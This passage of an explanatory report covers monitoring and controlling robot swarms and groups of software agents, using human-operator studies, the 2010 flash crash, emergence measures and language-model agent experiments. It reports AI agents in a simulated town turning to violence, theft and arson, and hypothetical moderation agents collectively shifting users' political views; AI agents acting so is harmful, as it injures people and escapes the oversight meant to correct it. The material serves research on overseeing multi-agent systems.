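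A sudden increase in the number of robots can make a swarm harder to monitor. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of flocking drones and asked them the colour of the drone that had vanished. Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. Compared with a steady swarm of the same size, people did worse after eight drones were added and better after eight were removed. Real drones could often report such a loss automatically, so the task measures how well people keep track of a swarm rather than how well they diagnose its problems.

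### Does a person provide an independent check?

An operator who trusts the monitor without checking it adds no new evidence. In *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues had people manage simulated drones that had to make 40 deliveries in six minutes. The operators could add drones, but each one raised the cost. With a display that predicted the finishing time, 46 of 60 people finished in time, compared with 29 of the same 60 without it.

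The researchers then gave another 60 people a random forecast, which always put the finish at least 200 seconds away. Again, 46 finished in time, compared with 25 without a forecast. The random forecast probably worked because it alarmed people into adding drones, and their cost per delivery rose from £51.46 to £54.40. When a third group tried both forecasts, the real one did not help significantly more people finish in time, but each delivery cost about £2 less with it.

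People were therefore willing to act on a meaningless number, although some complained about it afterwards. To make a person a useful second check, the interface should show measurements the alarm did not use, such as a camera view of the doorway.

Operators also have limited time. If the monitor with the 1 per cent false alarm rate made 360 checks an hour, it would raise about four false alarms, which would take an operator eight minutes at two minutes each. Ten such monitors would need 79 minutes of attention every hour, so most first alarms need an automatic response.

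### Robot, group or central monitor?

A robot that decides alone can act immediately and needs no radio. This suits braking, and the distributed simplex architecture works this way. But one robot cannot tell whether the rest of the swarm is stuck too.

A group of robots can correct individual mistakes by voting. If five robots each wrongly suspect a neighbour 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 0.9 per cent of the time. But if a guest blocks all their views in the same way, they all make the same mistakes, and the majority will still be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Voting also takes time and requires the robots to exchange messages.

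A central monitor, either a computer or a person, can compare distant parts of the swarm and weigh its task against other goals. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied human supervision in a military field exercise, where one person at a time commanded ground robots and drones through a virtual reality display. An algorithm classed the two commanders measured as overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 workload estimates, and both completed their missions. The robots planned their own routes and replaced one another when batteries ran low, which left the commander free to direct groups. The exercise is strong evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but it did not test whether that person would notice an unexpected group behaviour.

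Central control can also do harm if the operator misjudges the situation. *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Ashcraft, 2019) describes software that limited an operator's influence on a swarm. The software worked with simulated human input but failed with real people, so designers should test such safeguards with the people who will use them.

### What happens when the network splits?

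In the exercise that Adams and colleagues studied, robots needed a clear line of sight to a base station and periodically lost contact. A robot that is out of contact cannot receive a new order, so it needs instructions in advance. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to provide them. The operator draws the areas to explore or avoid, and every robot receives the whole drawing and plans its own part. The command stays in force until the operator changes it, and the rest of the swarm can continue if some robots drop out. The researchers demonstrated this with up to 50 simulated robots.

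Group decisions are more difficult. Suppose a swarm of 50 robots splits into groups of 30 and 20, and each group counts only the robots it can reach. Both groups can get a majority, and they may make opposite decisions. If a decision instead needs 26 votes, a majority of the full 50, only the larger group can act. Two separate groups can never both have 26 members, so they cannot make conflicting decisions. However, if the swarm splits into groups of 20, 15 and 15, no group has enough votes to decide.

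Whether an action needs a vote depends on whether it is safe when only some robots take it. Slowing down is usually safe, so each group can do it without the other's agreement. Changing the rule for who goes first at a doorway is not safe, because robots with different rules may both wait or both advance. That change should require a majority of the full swarm, and robots outside the majority should adopt a fallback until they can rejoin and check that they have the current rules. The swarm size used to calculate the majority must also be kept up to date, because a swarm that has permanently lost 25 of its 50 robots can never collect 26 votes.

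### A layered design for the cloakroom

The cloakroom swarm could combine these methods so that stronger responses need stronger evidence. Nobody has tested this combination, and a designer would need trials in the real building to set its times and limits.

| Stage | Method | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | Predictive simulation | Designers simulate a crowded evening, then try each response with all the robots | Designers |
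| At all times | Fallback | A robot brakes before a collision | Each robot |
| Every 10 seconds | Threshold triggers | The monitor checks the *AERoS* limits on stationary robots, as well as deliveries per minute | Central monitor |
| Every minute | Anomaly detection | The monitor compares the swarm with recordings of normal evenings | Central monitor |
| First alarm | Mild planned response | Robots heading for the trouble wait for 30 seconds | Central monitor, or nearby robots if they have lost contact |
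| Known behaviour confirmed | Specific planned response | At a blocked doorway, robots back away and wait for random times | Robots at the doorway |
| Problem persists or nobody can identify it | Fallback | Robots leave the exits clear and park in marked bays, a few at a time | Staff, or each robot after a set time without contact |
| Trouble began after an update | Rollback | All the robots return to the previous program but keep their delivery records | Staff, once every robot has parked |

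Simulation appears only in the preparation stage because guests' movements are hard to predict. A designer could also use it during the event if trials showed that it predicted queues well enough to choose between a few prepared plans.

Suppose five of the 50 robots block a doorway at 8 p.m. Each raises a flag after 10 seconds, and the monitor raises an alarm within 20 seconds. The monitor then holds back the robots heading for that doorway and waits 30 seconds. If deliveries per minute have also fallen, the five robots back away and try again after random delays.

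Backing away resets the timer that detects stationary robots, so the monitor should also time how long each guest has been waiting. If guests are still waiting two minutes later, it alerts a member of staff and shows them the camera view. If the cause is still unclear, the member of staff can send the robots to their bays. The bays have to be large enough for all 50 robots and leave the boxes within reach so that people can hand out jackets themselves.

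Restarting also needs a plan, because releasing 50 robots at once could recreate the jam. In the experiment by Hunt and colleagues, large jumps made people less accurate just when an operator most needs to notice a problem. Staff could release five robots at a time and wait for deliveries to settle before releasing the next five.

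## Do these methods work for groups of software agents?

Software agents are programs that act by themselves, such as trading programs or assistants built on language models. Some of these methods are easier to use with them than with robots. An operator can copy an agent's memory and settings exactly and restore them without having to move any machines back to their earlier positions. Pausing an agent also avoids the physical risks of stopping a robot, which might fall or block a doorway.

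However, software agents can act faster than people can respond. Suppose 100 agents handle refunds for an online shop, and each takes one action a second. If a person needs a minute to notice a problem and stop them, the agents will take another 6,000 actions in that time. The monitor therefore has to start the response without waiting for a person.

Some effects are also permanent. If the agents wrongly refund 500 customers, the shop can restore its database, but it cannot take back money customers have already spent. It would need compensating actions, as the cloakroom robots did when they handed over the wrong jacket.

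### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within about half an hour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, puts the fall at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The crash is a rare test of an automatic trigger, a pause and a reversal in one system.

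Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes their joint findings, released on 30 September 2010.

The regulators traced the crash to a large sale of E-Minis, futures contracts that follow an index of 500 large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

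High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell many times a second, bought some of these contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. If reselling raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program would aim to sell 2,700 in the next minute instead of 900, even if nobody new wanted to keep the contracts.

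In 14 seconds just after 2:45 p.m., the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. A monitor that measured only volume would have shown a very busy market, even though few buyers were keeping what they bought.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. Investors reducing their holdings had sold about 80,000 in all, while those adding to theirs had bought only about 50,000. The sales were 13 times as large as in the same period on the three previous days.

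### A pause of five seconds

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange, CME, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when carrying out the waiting orders would move the price too far. It is therefore a threshold trigger that uses a very short-term prediction.

After the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers arrived. Prices stabilised and then began to rise, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51 p.m. The pause seems to have interrupted the feedback without removing its original cause. The timing makes this explanation fairly convincing, although we can't compare the outcome with what would have happened without a pause.

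The five-second pause was too short for a person to diagnose anything, but it gave trading programs time to respond to the new prices. Such a short pause does little harm if the alarm is false, so the decision rule in the previous section would have justified pausing even if a crash had been unlikely.

The pause applied only to E-Minis, and a bigger crisis in ordinary shares began at about the same time. Many firms had set their trading programs to stop when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check what was happening. This was sensible for one firm, but when many firms stopped together, few buyers were left. Waymo's cars caused a similar problem when many of them stopped to ask for help and blocked San Francisco's streets.

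Some of the remaining orders met stub quotes, which are offers at absurd prices that firms post only because they have to quote something. Some shares therefore sold for a cent and others for $100,000, but these trades were exceptions. FOW reports that about 2 billion shares worth $56 billion changed hands between 2:40 and 3 p.m., and the regulators found that more than 98 per cent of them traded within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

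Hammond and colleagues note that, according to later studies, high-frequency programs made the crash worse but did not cause it. The order of events still shows how programs that each follow their own rules can produce a collapse that none of their owners intended.

### Cancelling the trades

The exchanges afterwards cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. All were at prices at least 60 per cent away from a reference price, which the SEC says was typically the last sale before the disruption.

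This left many losses in place. Suppose a share traded at $40 before the crash. An investor who sold it for $15 got it back because that price was 62.5 per cent too low, but one who sold it for $17 did not, because that price was only 57.5 per cent too low, and so ended up worse off despite selling at a better price.

Cancellation could also cause new losses. Suppose a trader bought the share for $15 and sold it for $38 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the trader would have sold a share they no longer owned. Buying a replacement at $40 would turn a profit of $23 into a loss of $2. To avoid this, the exchange would have had to cancel the later sale as well, and perhaps whatever its buyer did next. The same problem arises when only one robot in a swarm rolls back.

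Traders also could not tell in advance which trades the exchanges would cancel. The 60 per cent limit was not in any rule, and the SEC described the process as opaque. A firm that fears its purchases may be cancelled while its sales stand has a good reason to stop buying in a crash, when the market most needs buyers.

### How regulators changed the triggers

The US market already had a rule that halted trading in all shares after a fall of at least 10 per cent, but the fall on 6 May was just over 9 per cent, according to Bloomberg Law. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent.

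They also introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, beginning with the 500 companies in the index. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. A halt on only one exchange would have sent orders to the others.

The Federal Register (2010) published the SEC's approval of clearer cancellation rules that September. If a disruption affected 20 or more shares, the exchanges would cancel trades priced at least 30 per cent away from the reference price. If a circuit breaker had halted a single share, the threshold was 3 to 10 per cent, depending on the share's price. Under the 30 per cent rule, the investor who sold at $17 would have got the share back.

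In November 2010 the SEC banned stub quotes. From 2013 the exchanges replaced the halts for individual shares with price bands, which block trades at prices too far from the share's recent average. A blocked trade never has to be reversed, so the bands avoid the problems of cancelling trades. Most of these changes applied to the market as a whole and did not require firms to rewrite their trading programs.

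### Emergent behaviour among language-model agents

Language-model agents communicate in ordinary language and can do a much wider range of tasks than trading programs. Hammond and colleagues worry mainly that a group of these agents might acquire dangerous abilities or behave as though it had a goal of its own.

One example is a set of moderation programs on a social network. Each program only filters content or tries to increase engagement, but together they steadily shift users' political views. Testing each program separately would not reveal this shift.

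Hammond and colleagues call discussions of collective agency among advanced AI agents speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no example. *AI: the swarm is here* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a later case, in which agents coordinated through a shared message board without a commander.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require automatic pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, when a group's behaviour crosses set limits. They cite the trading halts of 2010 as a precedent. They also suggest limiting how many agents interact and controlling whether agents update at the same time. They have not tested these proposals on language-model agents.

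### Measuring emergence in a team

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether teams of language-model agents behave as more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents running GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

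The task is difficult for agents that all behave alike. Suppose the target is 55 and ten agents each guess 5, for a total of 50. If they all raise their guesses by one, the total is 60, and if they all lower them again, it is back to 50. They can repeat this forever. If only five of them raise their guesses, the total reaches 55.

Riedl tested three prompts, each with 200 teams. The first was a plain prompt that gave only the rules. The second gave each agent a persona, including an occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

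One of Riedl's measures compares how well the whole group and its individual members predict the group's next error:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁), summed over all the agents k

I is mutual information, which could be used to detect coordination between robots' headings. Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. A positive score means the group's error contains information about the next round beyond what the agents provide individually.

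Another measure tests whether three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

| Prompt | Evidence that S is above zero | Evidence that three agents predict the next error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Very strong (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | None (p = 0.97) |
| Personas | Very strong (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | None (p = 0.85) |
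| Personas and thinking about others | Moderate (p = 0.02) | Very strong (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

Riedl concludes that all the teams can show emergence, but that only the last prompt produces stable coordination towards the goal. But the prompts made no significant difference to the overall success rate. Teams did better when their members both aligned with the goal and contributed different things; neither property alone predicted success.

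The results are good evidence that prompts change how a team coordinates, but a monitor could not yet use S to judge a single team. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual teams passed a test that 5 per cent should pass by chance. The evidence for emergence comes from combining results from hundreds of teams.

S could also fail to detect agents that all move together. If ten agents always moved in exactly the same way, each one's guess would predict the next error as well as the group's error did. If each gave 0.5 bits of information about the next error, S would be strongly negative, at 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = −4.5. Riedl acknowledges that such overlap can hide emergence, and therefore uses other measures alongside S. The study also covers only one task.

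Designers may find some simpler results more useful. In preliminary trials, each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent, so going from 3 agents to 15 would cut them by nearly two-thirds. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50 per cent. Randomness probably helps for the same reason that random waiting times help two robots get through a doorway.

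More capable models do not necessarily avoid the problem. In Riedl's tests, agents running Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to coordinate. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language-model agents competing for a limited resource coordinated no better than people or simple baseline programs.

### Giving agents an undo command

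*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested undo with a team of language-model agents that repairs faults in cloud services. Some agents detect and diagnose a fault, and others try to fix it. Only one agent at a time may change the service, and it can make only a limited number of changes before the team checks the result. If the service is worse than before, the team undoes the changes and tries another repair.

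Having software agents take turns avoids much of the difficulty of restoring a robot swarm. If two agents changed the service at the same time, undoing one agent's work might remove something the other's work depended on. However, taking turns prevents agents from making repairs in parallel.

STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier systems on two sets of test problems, and the researchers found that undo contributed to the improvement. This is good evidence that undo helps agents experiment safely in a system that one organisation controls. It is weaker evidence about undesired emergent behaviour, because the agents were repairing faults in the service rather than problems in how they interacted with each other.

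Undoing an agent's actions also depends on how the service's condition is measured. If an agent restored a website but sent every customer a duplicate bill, a check that only tested whether the website was running would not trigger a reversal.

### Does safety depend on the shared environment?

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that making each agent safe is not enough. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and return with a full catch. Since nobody punishes the ten, fewer boats may turn back next time.

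Bariach and Law argue that AI agents could face the same problem, because agents that are safe individually can still produce a bad result together, and because some agents in any open environment will not be safe. The two authors still consider training safe agents essential, but want equal effort to go into the conditions and incentives under which agents interact.

A fine could change what the captains do. If a catch is worth G, and a boat that ignores the warning has a probability q of paying a fine F, turning back is financially better when qF > G. For a catch worth £1,000 and a one-in-five chance of being fined, the fine must be more than £5,000. An environment can therefore restrain agents without changing their goals, but only if somebody can detect violations and collect the fines.

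The flash crash supports the argument because the exchange's pause worked without changing any firm's program. The crash also shows that individual caution can fail, since the firms that stopped trading to protect themselves made the shortage of buyers worse.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gives more direct evidence from five language-model agents sharing a simulated fishery that would collapse if they took too much. In one version, the agents could propose and vote on rules, and the simulation enforced those that passed. When fish were abundant, this raised the share of communities in which all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to support all five.

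Good rules therefore helped, but they could not make up for a lack of fish. Whether the agents passed a law to remove one of their number also depended on when the removal took effect and whether the ballot named the agent.

The strongest evidence against relying on the environment comes from Emergence World, a simulated town in which ten agents live for weeks of simulated time. They have more than 120 tools and can work, vote, make laws, steal and set fire to buildings. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes what happened when different models ran the agents.

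| Model running the agents | Agents left | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0 of 10 | Extreme violence, with all the agents lost within four days |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | Conflict and destruction of property towards the end |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Little violence |
| A mixture of models | 3 of 10 | Most of the agents lost |

The town was the same each time, so the choice of model appears to matter a great deal. But each model ran in only one world, so chance may explain part of the difference. The researchers also did not vary the environment, so the comparison cannot show how much it matters. A better test would run every model many times, with and without enforced rules.

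This evidence supports the modest version of Bariach and Law's claim, that a safe model is not enough. It does not show that a well-designed environment could make up for unsafe models.

It is also unclear who would enforce the rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that agents on the open internet have no common rules or way to settle disputes, whereas a platform can set rules for its own agents. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. He suggests dividing powers between several institutions, as financial markets do. Those institutions would have to coordinate. In the flash crash, for example, the pause in futures trading did not protect shares.

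### Where the comparison with robots fails

A robot usually affects only the robots near it, so a jam starts in one place and spreads no faster than the robots can drive or pass messages. A software agent can send a message to thousands of others at once, or affect them all by changing a price. Methods that compare a robot with its neighbours are also harder to apply, because software agents have no physical neighbours. A monitor would have to choose which agents to compare, such as those doing the same task.

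Voting is less reliable among software agents because they can be copied. An owner who added 1,000 copies of one agent to a group of 100 would have 91 per cent of the votes within seconds. To do the same in a robot swarm, somebody would have to build 1,000 robots. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers so that they can build up reputations. A voting system could also use identifiers to limit each owner to one vote, if it could verify who the owners were.

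Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same time. For example, 1,000 agents can all read the same misleading web page, whereas robots with identical programs receive different sensor readings. Hammond and colleagues warn that instability could grow if a few models make the decisions for a very large number of agents.

For predictive simulation, a monitor can run exact copies of its own agents, so it doesn't have to model friction or worn wheels. But a copy of a language model usually takes as long to answer as the original, which makes looking ahead harder than it was for the consequence engine. The monitor can save time by skipping delays, such as the wait for a customer's reply, but it then has to predict what the customer will write.

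A robot swarm also usually has one owner, who can install the same stop command on every robot. Agents in a market belong to many owners, who may refuse to share their programs or accept an update. CME could pause every firm's E-Mini trades because all the orders passed through its computers. Agents that deal with each other directly over the internet may have no shared system that anyone could pause.
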